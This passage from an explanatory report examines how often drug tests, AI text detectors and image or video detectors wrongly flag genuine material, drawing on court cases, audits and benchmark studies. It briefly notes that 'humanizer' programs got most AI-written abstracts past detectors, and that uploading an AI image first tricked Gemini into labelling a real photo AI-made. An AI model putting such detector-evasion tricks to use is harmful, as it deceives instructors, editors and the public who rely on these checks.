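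The survey findings explain why nobody has a firm count. Reason reports that 89% of prosecutors' offices allowed guilty pleas without a confirmatory test, and nearly 70% of laboratories said they were not asked to review samples once there was a plea agreement. A false positive that ends in a plea therefore looks the same as a correct positive in the statistics. The Reason Foundation's *Study estimates that 30,000 people are arrested each year* proposes that states require laboratory confirmation before a court accepts a plea, or let defendants withdraw the plea when the laboratory finds no drug.

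### What a laboratory owes the person tested

A testing company usually has a contract with an employer or a government, but not with the person whose sample it tests. *Landon v. Kroll Laboratory Specialists* concerned whether that person can sue the company.

In 2007, Eric Landon was on probation in Orange County, New York, when Kroll reported that his saliva sample contained THC. The county began proceedings against him, and his probation was extended. Claims Journal's *New York Court Allows Negligence Claim on Drug Tester* (2013) notes that a private blood test from the same day and a later county urine test were both negative. Landon alleged that Kroll had used a lower cutoff than the collection kit's manufacturer recommended and had not confirmed the result by mass spectrometry.

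In October 2013, New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that Kroll owed Landon a duty of care. The New York Appellate Digest's *Lab Conducting Blood Tests for Drugs Owed Duty of Care to Plaintiff* reproduces Judge Lippman's reasoning that the sample was Landon's own, the harm followed directly from the report, and the laboratory was in the best position to prevent a false positive. The laboratory's contract with the county therefore did not protect it from Landon's claim.

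The court took Landon's allegations as true in deciding whether the case could proceed. Kroll denied that the result was wrong. A jury later found the laboratory negligent, and an appeals court upheld that finding in 2023 but cut the damages, according to the Professional Negligence Law Reporter's *Laboratory liable to probationer for false drug test* (2023). Landon had waited 16 years by then.

The duty has limits. In *Pasternack v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, brought by a part-time pilot, the same court held in 2016 that breaking "ministerial" federal testing rules does not by itself make a laboratory liable. The broken rule must affect the test's scientific integrity. Another New York court declined to hold a treatment center and a laboratory liable for failing to warn that their results met only clinical standards. The New York Appellate Digest's *Drug Treatment and Drug Testing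 Facilities* reports that those results had been used as evidence in court.

In 2025 a federal judge applied *Landon* to the maker of a drug test. Ruben Wills, a former New York City councilman, was on work release from prison when the same sample twice tested positive for buprenorphine on a Microgenics kit. He lost his place in the program and a chance at early parole, and stayed in prison three extra days. Microgenics cited *Peranzo* and argued that a kit with 98% accuracy met the standard of care. In *Wills v. Microgenics Corporation*, Cogan (2025) answered that *Peranzo* concerned what the Constitution requires, and that professional standards can require more. He sent the case to trial for a jury to decide whether the result was false and whether the company should have told the prisons to confirm it.

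### Objections to confirmed testing

Even a correct mass spectrometry result doesn't show exactly when someone used a drug. A urine test for marijuana measures a breakdown product that can remain for weeks in a regular user, so it can't show that a driver was impaired at work. The New York Appellate Digest's *Drug Testing* describes a 2014 case in which prosecutors sought a longer sentence for a defendant who had allegedly used marijuana during a one-week furlough. The appeals court held that a positive test did not prove the allegation, because the defendant could have used the drug before the furlough. Part 40 avoids this problem by making the presence of the drug the violation. Critics can reasonably object that this punishes some people who were never a danger on the road.

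Another objection is that the accused person has to explain the result, and an innocent person may not know what caused it. The woman at Albion was taking four prescribed medicines, none of them on the manufacturer's list of substances known to interfere with the test. She found the scientific literature "complicated and confusing", and after hearing two prison witnesses she believed that staff had run the test properly. Wills said he had not used the drug, and the committee that recommended his removal from work release cited his denial and his possession of Benadryl without a prescription.

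A confirmatory test would have helped both of them if their results were false, but it can't help when the result is correct and the rule is bad. Beaman objected that Ontario's child-protection system had imposed hair tests on people "among the poorest and most vulnerable members of our society", with little regard for their rights to privacy and due process. More accurate tests would have removed the false results, but parents would still have had to give hair samples to a child-protection agency.

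### Which steps made the difference

Testing by a different method was decisive in New York, and the department could have used it from the start by sending samples to the laboratory that already served its parole division. The August results also show why test results must go to someone who has the power to act and is bound by them. Microgenics kept one set of results to itself, and Kelly set the other aside. Under Part 40, the laboratory reports to a physician who must reach a decision under fixed rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the employer can withhold or ignore a negative result.

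Medical review alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Prison policy already required testing officers to ask medical staff about drugs that might interfere, but they did so inconsistently. Staff who did check had an incomplete list of interfering substances. Microgenics had learned from its own research that an over-the-counter antacid and a natural sweetener could cause a positive result on one of its kits, and it did not tell the department. A physician can judge whether a prescription explains a drug that the laboratory has identified, but has much less information when nobody knows which substance caused the signal.

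The rerun on the same machine, the technicians' inspections and the disciplinary hearing gave prisoners much less protection than they appeared to. At hearings, prisoners could question a Microgenics representative by telephone, and one representative told a prisoner that the test was 99.9% accurate. The Inspector General reviewed recordings of about 30 hearings and found that the company's representatives never mentioned that the kit's results needed confirmation by another method. Two men at Attica escaped punishment because staff had not offered them the chance to consult someone before the hearing, and their denials of drug use played no part in the dismissal.

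These cases provide little evidence about whether seals and signatures work, since none of them was about a switched sample. But poor records made the damage harder to measure. The outside laboratory rejected 18 of the 158 positives that the prisons recorded sending it, and the Inspector General could not fully review the rest because the department had kept incomplete results and had not labeled samples well enough.

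## How often do text detectors flag people who wrote their own words?

An AI detector's published error rate can mislead if the vendor measured it on writing unlike the writing an instructor or editor will check. The accuracy scores that New York's prisons relied on had a similar flaw, because they came from samples that contained none of the medicines that can fool a test kit. The most reliable test of how often a detector wrongly flags people uses writing from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hardly anyone could have used AI to write it, so nearly every flag is wrong.

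### Writing from before ChatGPT

The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied come closest to ordinary student work. Each applicant wrote about five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applications are confidential, so the detector companies probably never trained on them. Over the application cycles from 2020 to 2022, GPTZero wrongly labeled at least one essay "AI" with high confidence for 0.8% of applicants on average. Pangram wrongly labeled at least one essay "AI" for 0.3%.

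Pangram, like GPTZero, also has a "mixed" label. When the researchers counted "mixed" as a flag too, Pangram wrongly flagged 6.3% of applicants in 2020, 7.2% in 2021 and 11.9% in 2022, about twenty times as many as when they didn't count it. GPTZero flagged 4.7% to 6.8% a year when they counted both labels at any level of confidence.

All of these rates were highest in 2022. The deadline that year fell one day after ChatGPT came out, and Isley and colleagues assume that no applicant used AI. Earlier language models existed, so a few of the 2022 flags may have been correct.

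Extra text in a file can also change a detector's result. After software converted the applicants' documents to text, the researchers removed formatting codes, page headers and the printed essay questions. This cleaning changed the label on 1,015 essays, or 2.7% of those from all six years, and 865 of them went from AI to not AI. An instructor who pastes in a whole page, including the assignment question, may get a flag that the student's own sentences would not have produced.

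Tests on published writing give similar or lower rates. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts that a leading scientific journal had published between 2009 and 2018. Pangram classified 4,999 as fully human and one as fully AI-generated, a false positive rate of 0.02%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for such abstracts could be as high as 0.11%.

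Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on more kinds of writing, using 1,992 passages from before 2020 that included news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels. With the cutoff at 0.5, the commercial detectors Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero flagged none, 0.1% and 0.7% of the passages, respectively. A free detector built on the RoBERTa language model and trained to recognize GPT-2 output flagged 95%. Someone who checks a student's essay with a free tool they found online could therefore get a result that means almost nothing.

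| Human writing tested | GPTZero | Pangram | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays, 2020–22 (Isley and colleagues) | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% | not tested |
| 5,000 journal abstracts, 2009–18 (Nakajima and Mizuno) | not tested | 0.02% | not tested |
| 1,992 passages in six genres, before 2020 (Jabarian and Imas) | 0.7% | 0% | 0.1% |

*False positive rates per document, counting only the "AI" label, or a score of at least 0.5 in the last row.*

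The overall averages hide differences between genres. Half of the passages in the third row are excerpts from novels, some with punctuation so old-fashioned that a readability formula counted a whole excerpt as one sentence. These excerpts are hard to mistake for ChatGPT's writing, and they lower the average. On Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% and Pangram 0.5%. Even these figures make the detectors look better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cutoff for each genre using the same passages they then scored. Pangram's best cutoff was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 0.999 for résumés, and an ordinary user has no way of knowing which cutoff is best.

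The research group Epoch AI collected 495 passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction, which is one in ten of the fiction passages. Flagging none of the 495 does not establish an error rate of zero, because a detector that wrongly flagged 0.6% of passages would still make no errors on that many about one time in twenty.

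The best commercial detectors therefore seem to flag well under 1% of unassisted essays and articles of a few hundred words, as long as the user counts only the "AI" label. That is a much lower rate than detectors had in 2023, but it still leads to many wrong accusations when an institution checks everything. At a rate of 0.7%, the university in the earlier example, with 400,000 documents a year, would get up to 2,800 wrong flags instead of 80.

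### Text that AI polished

Detectors flag people's own writing far more often after AI has edited or polished it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, researchers ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, and neither detector flagged any. They then asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. For 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after polishing were 80% and 49%.

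Pangram flagged about 197 of 306 abstracts from 2013–15 that Gemini had polished. Those flags are right about the text, since Gemini chose many of the words, but whether they support an accusation depends on the rule. If the rule forbids AI wording, Pangram missed about 109 violations. If it allows polishing, acting on the flags would mean about 197 false accusations.

Pangram separates human from AI wording more sharply than GPTZero does, so it flags more of the people who had permission to polish their work with AI. At a cutoff of 0.4, Pangram flagged 85% of recent polished abstracts and GPTZero flagged 49%. Raising the cutoff to 0.6 lowered those shares only to 80% and 48%.

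The polishing prompt asked Gemini to make the abstract sound more human and to change at least something, and did not limit it to correcting grammar. A student who asks only for a spelling check may therefore be much less likely to be flagged. NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, tested this because one category of its papers allowed AI only for copyediting and similar small changes. The organizers took ten 100-word passages from 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 edit them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading or light copyediting, and none when the model had written the last 20% or less of the passage.

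Ten passages are too few to show how often Pangram flags proofread writing. If it flagged one proofread passage in ten, it would still clear all ten about a third of the time. The passages were also short, and in the organizers' other experiments Pangram detected less AI text when it checked about 100 words at a time. A full essay with the same light editing might be more likely to be flagged.

Pangram usually splits a document into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window that it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI text. The document's score is the share of windows flagged. One heavily edited paragraph can therefore cause a whole window to be flagged, and a paper with such a paragraph on every page can score 100%. When the organizers switched to windows of about 100 words, the share of submissions scoring 90% or more dropped from 42.7% to 12.7%. The average score of ten papers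 written entirely by ChatGPT dropped only from 100% to 91%. Some of the decline among submissions must come from missed AI text, but much of it probably comes from papers in which people and AI both wrote parts of each page.

Vendors have begun to separate these cases. Pangram describes a model called EditLens that sorts text into five groups, from fully human through light, medium and heavy AI editing to fully AI-generated. These labels could help an instructor who allows light AI editing, if the instructor knows how often the detector confuses it with heavy editing. But the labels describe only the wording, so they cannot show whether the student or the chatbot supplied the argument.

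### Writers working in a second language

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they discriminate against people writing in a second language. It goes back to a 2023 experiment, recounted by Schnell, in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

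To test whether predictable wording caused the false positives, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays. The average flag rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI wording.

Later evidence suggests that newer detectors are not biased against non-native English writers. Schnell cites a 2024 study by Yang Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Isley and colleagues report no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or applicants who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores.

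The admissions result can rule out a gap as large as the one in 2023, but not a small one. If about half of the 7,462 applications date from before ChatGPT, GPTZero's error rate of 0.8% means it wrongly flagged about 30 people. With so few errors, a detector that wrongly flagged 1.0% of international applicants and 0.6% of domestic ones would be hard to distinguish from one that flagged both groups at the same rate. These people were also applying to a competitive American master's program, so their English was probably better than that of many first-year students abroad or in language courses.

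Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors on non-native writers' manuscripts before and after professional editing. This avoided comparing groups of people, who differ in subject and experience as well as in language. The editing company let its editors use AI only to catch mechanical errors. For the 104,752 pairs of unedited and edited manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

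That range overstates how much the detectors disagree about the writing. The researchers rescaled every detector's output to between 0 and 1 and used 0.5 as the cutoff for all of them. Four older methods that score the predictability of words put almost every document above 0.5, which mainly shows that the cutoff was wrong for them. Comparing each detector's results before and after editing is more informative. After a person edited the manuscripts, the share wrongly flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while the share wrongly flagged by MAGE, another detector, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Hiring a human editor could therefore make an author more likely to be wrongly flagged by one tool and less likely by another. Editing made almost no difference for Binoculars, an open detector with a false positive rate near zero.

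The study included no native speakers for comparison and no commercial detector, so it can't show whether GPTZero or Pangram treats second-language writers worse. Its results fit with the other two. Style still affects many open detectors, as it did in 2023, and the one modern test of a commercial product on second-language writers found no gap.

Detectors can be unfair in another way even if they are equally accurate for everyone. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. It showed no such gap on the older essays, so the most likely explanation is that more international applicants used AI, which this program forbade. In a course that allows AI polishing, the same pattern would mean that second-language writers, who have the most reason to polish, faced the most accusations for something permitted.

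Similar arguments have arisen over African writers. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, a blog post defending the detector, reports another blogger's test of the *Pan African Review*. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the journal published before 2024. Whitcomb also quotes the objection that Pangram may have trained on those articles and learned to recognize them as human. The same doubt applies to any test on old text that was freely available online, including the journal abstracts. Tests on confidential material, such as the admissions essays, are less open to this doubt.

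### What vendors claim

The home page of Pangram's *AI Detector* advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy", and the company claims one false positive per 10,000 fully human texts for EditLens. Independent results on human text are consistent with these figures. But accuracy counts both human text that is flagged and AI text that is missed, so it depends on the mix of texts tested. The version of Pangram that cleared 4,999 of 5,000 human abstracts also labeled 79.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a recent model from Meta, as fully human. On an even mix of human abstracts and those rewrites, it would be about 60% accurate.

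Turnitin's false positive rate is higher for sentences than for whole documents. In 2023 the company said it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of documents, counting only those in which it attributed more than 20% of the text to AI. It put the rate for single sentences at about 4%. At that rate, a human-written essay of 100 sentences would have four highlighted sentences on average. An essay with four would not count as a false positive, because 4% is below the 20% threshold. An instructor who calls in a student over one highlighted passage is relying on sentence-level detection, which has the higher error rate. None of the tests by Isley, Jabarian, Epoch AI and their colleagues included Turnitin, although it is the detector many students are most likely to face.

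Companies' tests of their rivals can also be unreliable. In 2024, Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* gave Originality.ai a false positive rate of 9.24%, which Pangram called "simply too high to be practical". Jabarian and Imas later measured a rate of 0.1% with the cutoff at 0.5, and Epoch AI measured 4%. The texts were different and Originality.ai may have improved since Pangram's test, but someone who read only Pangram's report would have a badly outdated view of the detector.

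The outside tests vary in how independent they are. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its software, and Pangram did the same for *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. That paper still reached an unflattering result, as its title suggests.

Workado advertised its AI content detector as 98% accurate. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance, because the model worked properly only on academic writing. The resulting order forbids Workado to make accuracy claims for such products unless it has reliable evidence for them at the time. The order binds only Workado, but buyers of other detectors can usefully ask what kind of writing an advertised accuracy figure came from.

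### Missed AI text

Detectors miss AI text much more often than they wrongly flag human text. In Epoch AI's test, the three commercial products caught nearly all AI text written from a simple prompt but missed 10% to 18% of passages in which AI imitated a particular author. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models condense abstracts to key points and then turn the points back into abstracts. Pangram's miss rate on these ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to escape detection, got more than 96% of AI-written abstracts past both Pangram and GPTZero.

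Misses also make the remaining flags less trustworthy. In the earlier example with 100 rule-breakers among 1,000 writers, 91% of the flags were right. If most of those rule-breakers use a humanizer and the detector catches 20 of them instead of 90, it still wrongly flags 9 people, so only 69% of the flags are right. The people still flagged are careless rule-breakers, unlucky honest writers, and those who polished their work openly.

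Trying to keep up with new models can add false flags. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a separate detector for each of the 23 models, set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts, and counted an abstract as flagged if any detector flagged it. The combination caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because the detectors did not all wrongly flag the same ones. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. When they retuned the combination to wrongly flag as few abstracts as the single detector, it still missed one in six of those rewrites.

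### Why the finished text sets a limit

Some error is unavoidable for any detector that sees only the finished text. Schnell explains this by imagining two lotteries that draw essays, one for human writers and one for AI. A detector can do no better than to know both lotteries perfectly and guess whichever was more likely to produce the essay in front of it. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that only three essays are possible:

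| Essay | Chance that a human writes it | Chance that AI writes it | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | AI |
| B | 30% | 30% | either |
| C | 50% | 10% | human |

If half of all essays come from each source, the best guesser is still wrong whenever the less likely source wrote the essay. The error rate is half of 20% + 30% + 10%, which is 30%. No amount of training data would reduce it. The general formula uses the total variation distance, written TV, which measures how far apart the two lotteries are:

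TV = ½ × the sum, over all possible texts, of |P(human writes it) − P(AI writes it)|

smallest possible average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

In the example, TV is ½ × (40% + 0% + 40%) = 40%, and ½ × (1 − 0.4) gives 30% again. TV is also the largest possible gap between the share of AI essays a detector catches and the share of human essays it wrongly flags. Flagging only essay A reaches that 40-point maximum, catching 60% of AI essays and wrongly flagging 20% of human ones. A detector that never wrongly flagged anyone would have to flag nothing, because a human might have written any of the three essays. The 5-point limit in Garland's model of students whose prose resembles AI is the same quantity, measured for one writer at a time.

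The formula leaves open how much human and AI writing overlap, so it does not show that detection fails in practice. Pangram's single error in 5,000 abstracts suggests the overlap is very small when a person wrote without help and the AI text is of a kind the detector has learned. Longer texts are usually easier to classify because each extra sentence can add evidence. Schnell cites theoretical work on how much more text a detector needs when human and AI writing differ only slightly, and other work showing that paraphrasing can shrink the difference.

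A schoolchild's exam answer, a lawyer's contract and a novelist's fifteenth revision have different statistical patterns, so a detector that separates one group's writing well from AI text may do worse with another's. Each new AI model also adds another set of patterns that the detector has to distinguish from human writing.

Detectors are most limited when a chatbot has polished the text. One student may write a paragraph and accept a chatbot's rewording, while another gives the chatbot a detailed outline and submits the result. If the two texts are identical, any detector must give them the same score, even though the rule may permit the first and forbid the second. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the text, such as drafts or the student's answers to questions.

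### Writers and texts that the tests left out

The tests cover admissions essays, published articles and reviews far better than coursework. None of them used a commercial detector on a large collection of lab reports, reflective essays or answers to set questions written before ChatGPT. Such work often follows a template, and in a first-year laboratory course hundreds of students may describe the same experiment in nearly the same terms. Universities could test this by running the detector they use on coursework they kept from before November 2022. They would need to check that the vendor had not trained on it and submit the files in the form that instructors use.

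None of the studies reports separate error rates for autistic, dyslexic or other neurodivergent writers. Someone who prefers fixed phrases and a rigid structure might write prose that a detector scores as predictable, and someone who relies on spelling and grammar software might unintentionally pick up AI wording. Both guesses are plausible, but the published rates can neither support nor refute them.

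The main tests also used English text. A false positive rate measured in English is weak evidence of the rate in Turkish or Japanese, where the detector may have been trained on far less human writing and where word boundaries and the conventions of formal prose differ. Second-language writers who write in their own language and have AI translate the draft are a separate group, because they wrote the argument but the English wording came from the model.

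The detectors have had only one small test on short texts, in which Jabarian and Imas ran them on about 160 human-written passages of under 50 words. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% of the reviews among them, and Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews. Originality.ai gave no score for some of the passages, which is arguably the right response to so little text. Error rates for discussion posts, short exam answers and cover notes are likely to be several times higher than those for full essays.

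Detectors are hardest to test on writing since 2022, because nobody can be sure a person wrote it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or their prose may look more like AI's. None of 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015 were flagged, which makes AI use the likelier explanation, but people may have picked up the chatbots' style since then. Essays that students write under supervision, without a computer, would be a fairer test.

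The software also changes. On September 30, 2026, Pangram retired version 3.3.2, which had cleared Epoch AI's 495 passages and all but one of the 5,000 journal abstracts, and which NeurIPS had used on its submissions. If the current version flags a student's essay, neither the student nor the university can rely on those figures.

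## How often do image and video detectors call real pictures fake?

The best text detectors wrongly flag well under 1% of unassisted essays. Image and video detectors wrongly flag genuine news material more often, and their error rates vary too much between tools to give a single figure.

Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five commercial detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They used 15 genuine pictures of the US-Iran war from outlets such as Reuters and The New York Times, and counted any score of 50% or more as a flag. ScamAI flagged six of the 15, ZeroGPT flagged three, and AI or Not flagged one. Hive and Sightengine flagged none. The false positive rate across all 75 checks was 13.3%.

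Fifteen pictures are too few to rank the tools. The auditors also used each vendor's free or cheapest model, so a newsroom that pays for a better one may see fewer errors.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test of 24 detectors. It included 638 photographs whose credits or archive records showed where they came from. Their subjects were similar to those of 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, mostly with claims about public events. Ten of the detectors were purpose-built visual ones, used with a cutoff of 0.5. The other 14 were multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images, and they answered real or fake.

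| Kind of detector | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged | Average | AI pictures caught, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 visual detectors | 1.7–26.5% | 11.6% | 27.6% |
| 6 multimodal models trained for forensics | 3.1–49.5% | 17.8% | 38.7% |
| 8 general-purpose multimodal models | 1.4–16.6% | 5.6% | 51.9% |

If an editor checks 1,000 pictures and 100 of them are AI-made, the average visual detector would flag about 28 of the AI-made pictures and 104 genuine photographs, so only 21% of its flags would be right. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general-purpose model in the test, would flag 60 AI-made pictures and 14 genuine ones, so 81% of its flags would be right.

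Part of that advantage comes from knowledge of the news. Kimi K3, another general-purpose model, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Such knowledge doesn't help a photographer who has the first picture of an event, and the same reasoning could lead a model to reject a real picture of an unlikely scene. Yu and colleagues also warn that the models may have been exposed to some of the pictures before.

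Even the lowest error rate in the table is too high for routine screening. The German broadcaster DW has received an average of 140,000 agency images a day in 2026. If nearly all of them are genuine, a detector that wrongly flags 1.4% would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day.

### Laboratory scores and real-world scores

Researchers often report a detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so moving the cutoff does little to improve a detector whose AUC is near 0.5.

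In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on videos, recordings and images that people had flagged as possibly AI-made in 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. Open-source detectors that had an AUC close to 1 on academic collections lost about half of it on this material. GenConViT, the best of the video tools, fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

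| Material | Genuine items | Open-source tools | Best commercial tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 1,072 | 31–39% | about 21% |
| Audio | 1,110 | 36–100% | about 7% |
| Images | 767 | 22–99% | about 1–4% |

*Share of genuine items wrongly flagged. The open-source audio figures count four-second clips. The commercial figures follow from the tools' published precision and recall and the number of items of each kind.*

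These rates probably make detectors look worse than they would in routine screening, because someone had already found every item suspicious. They are a better guide to disputed recordings, which are the ones that lead to accusations. But the commercial audio figure makes those detectors look better than they are. When the labelers couldn't trace a recording, they called it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it, so the labels partly depend on the detectors' own results. Audio tools that the researchers retrained on this material still did worse on silence, background noise and languages other than English.

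The commercial versions date from December 2024, and newer tests still show a gap. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents, including genuine items that people had called deepfakes. The best academic or government tools reached an AUC of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos, and paid tools generally did better. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites further audits of commercial tools and public detection sites with similar findings.

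In the test by Yu and colleagues, all ten visual detectors scored lower than they had on average across eight other benchmarks. The strongest detector's balanced accuracy, which weights genuine and AI pictures equally, fell from 95% to 61%. Most of the loss came from AI pictures that the detectors missed, and five of the ten accepted genuine photographs more often than they had on the other benchmarks. A poor score on real-world material therefore doesn't by itself mean more false accusations.

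Some benchmarks are also easier than they look. Pandey (2026) found in *Déjà VAE* that every genuine photograph in Chameleon, a widely used collection of web images, is 500 pixels wide. Only one of its 11,170 AI pictures is, so a detector could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly by width alone.

### Blur, compression and phone cameras

Pandey set each detector's cutoff so that it flagged 5% of ordinary genuine photographs, then tested the detectors on slightly blurred genuine photographs. On the main test collection, SimLBR flagged 4% of the blurred photographs and AEROBLADE flagged 48%. AEROBLADE flags pictures that a generator can copy almost exactly, and blurred photographs are easier to copy because they have little fine detail.

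Developers can reduce this error by including blurred genuine photographs in the training data. With this change, one of Pandey's own detectors flagged 4.0% of the blurred photographs instead of 39.9%, but the share of AI pictures it caught fell by 8.6 percentage points.

Pictures that circulate online have usually lost detail to resizing and compression. In Lin and colleagues' political collection, 87% of the images were at 720p or 480p resolution, and the genuine ones differed statistically from the genuine photographs in laboratory collections. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause wrong flags, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these. In *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for studying such failures, distorting the images lowered the average AUC of off-the-shelf detectors from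 0.72 to 0.54. AUC reflects both wrong flags and misses.

Phone photographs are also difficult for detectors, since recent phones merge several exposures and clean up the result in software. *SSAFE* (2026) trained a detector separately on four image collections and tested it on photographs from recent smartphones and stock-picture sites. It wrongly flagged 1.7%, 3.2%, 34.4% or 70.3% of them, depending on the training collection. The worst result came from 50,000 training images and the best from 10,000, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number. Because the test mixed phone and stock pictures, it is unclear how much of the error comes from the phones.

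There is less evidence about screenshots. Yu and colleagues compared whole posts with cropped pictures only for the AI images, so their results don't show how often detectors flag screenshots of genuine photographs. Chandra and colleagues found that text laid over an image reduced the accuracy of retrained image detectors by 9% on average.

### Genuine pictures that detectors called fake

During the 2026 Iran war, false claims spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. He posted a video of himself in a café to show he was alive. Users on X ran it through Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts presented the result as proof of his death.

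Other pictures and videos from the same café confirmed that the recording was authentic. Blachez and colleagues think the detector flagged it because a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background. Hive was one of the two tools that wrongly flagged none of their 15 news pictures. Few people falsely reported dead or discredited can keep appearing in public until the rumor ends, as a prime minister can.

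Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied that AI had been used, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. The evidence that these pictures were real is weaker than in the Netanyahu case, because a politician may not know what an assistant's phone or editing app did to a file.

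Google's tool looks for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI products add to their output. Anyone can ask the Gemini chatbot to check a file, but Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* says that Gemini also uses "its own reasoning". An answer of "AI-made" may therefore rest partly on that reasoning and not only on the watermark.

Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that when a user uploaded two files in one chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second, so it labelled a real photograph as AI-made if the user had uploaded an AI picture first. Until Google fixed this in July, anyone could have produced a false result for a real photograph and posted a screenshot of only the second answer. The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers about an altered photograph of an arrested activist that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported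 that Google's AI had manipulated the photograph, but in a later test reported that Google's AI had not made it.

Such disputes go back at least to the Israel-Hamas war, when some detectors flagged a genuine photograph as fake or possibly fake, according to DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%*.

Examining a picture more closely rarely shows whether it is real. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted difficult examples into real and AI-generated, and they were right 54% of the time. Chandra and colleagues' labelers inspected each file and also searched for its original source. When a second labeler checked a sample of their decisions, one called an item real and the other called it fake in at most 2.1% of cases.

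### The liar's dividend

A wrong flag on an essay mainly harms its writer, but a wrong flag on a news photograph harms both the photographer and the person shown. It implies that the photographer fabricated evidence and that the person's injury or arrest never happened. The photographer probably still has the original file and the frames taken before and after it, which can help prove the picture is real. The person shown may not know who took the picture and so have to rely on a stranger for that proof.

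Calling a real picture fake also helps anyone who wants the public to disbelieve it. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a person can dismiss true evidence as fake, which legal scholars call the liar's dividend. Emmanuelle Saliba, a journalist who joined a detection company, said in CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that newsrooms now had to work on "proving reality" as well as exposing fakes.

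People can call real footage fake without a detector. After federal Border Patrol agents shot dead Alex Pretti, a Minneapolis nurse, a retired general shared an AI-altered picture that showed Pretti holding a gun instead of a phone. Authentic video then emerged of Pretti kicking a tail light off a federal vehicle 11 days before the shooting. Many users baselessly called that video AI-generated, according to Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone*.

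Someone making such a denial can cite a detector's score, which looks impartial, and can try several tools until one gives the answer they want. In the NewsGuard audit, between six and ten of the 15 genuine pictures were flagged by at least one of the five tools. Blurring a copy before uploading it could make a flag more likely.

### Photographs that are partly real

Blachez and colleagues also had chatbots edit each of the 15 pictures in two ways. One edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The other changed the picture's meaning, for example by adding a missile hitting a ship.

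| Detector | Genuine pictures flagged | Lightly retouched versions flagged | Falsified versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

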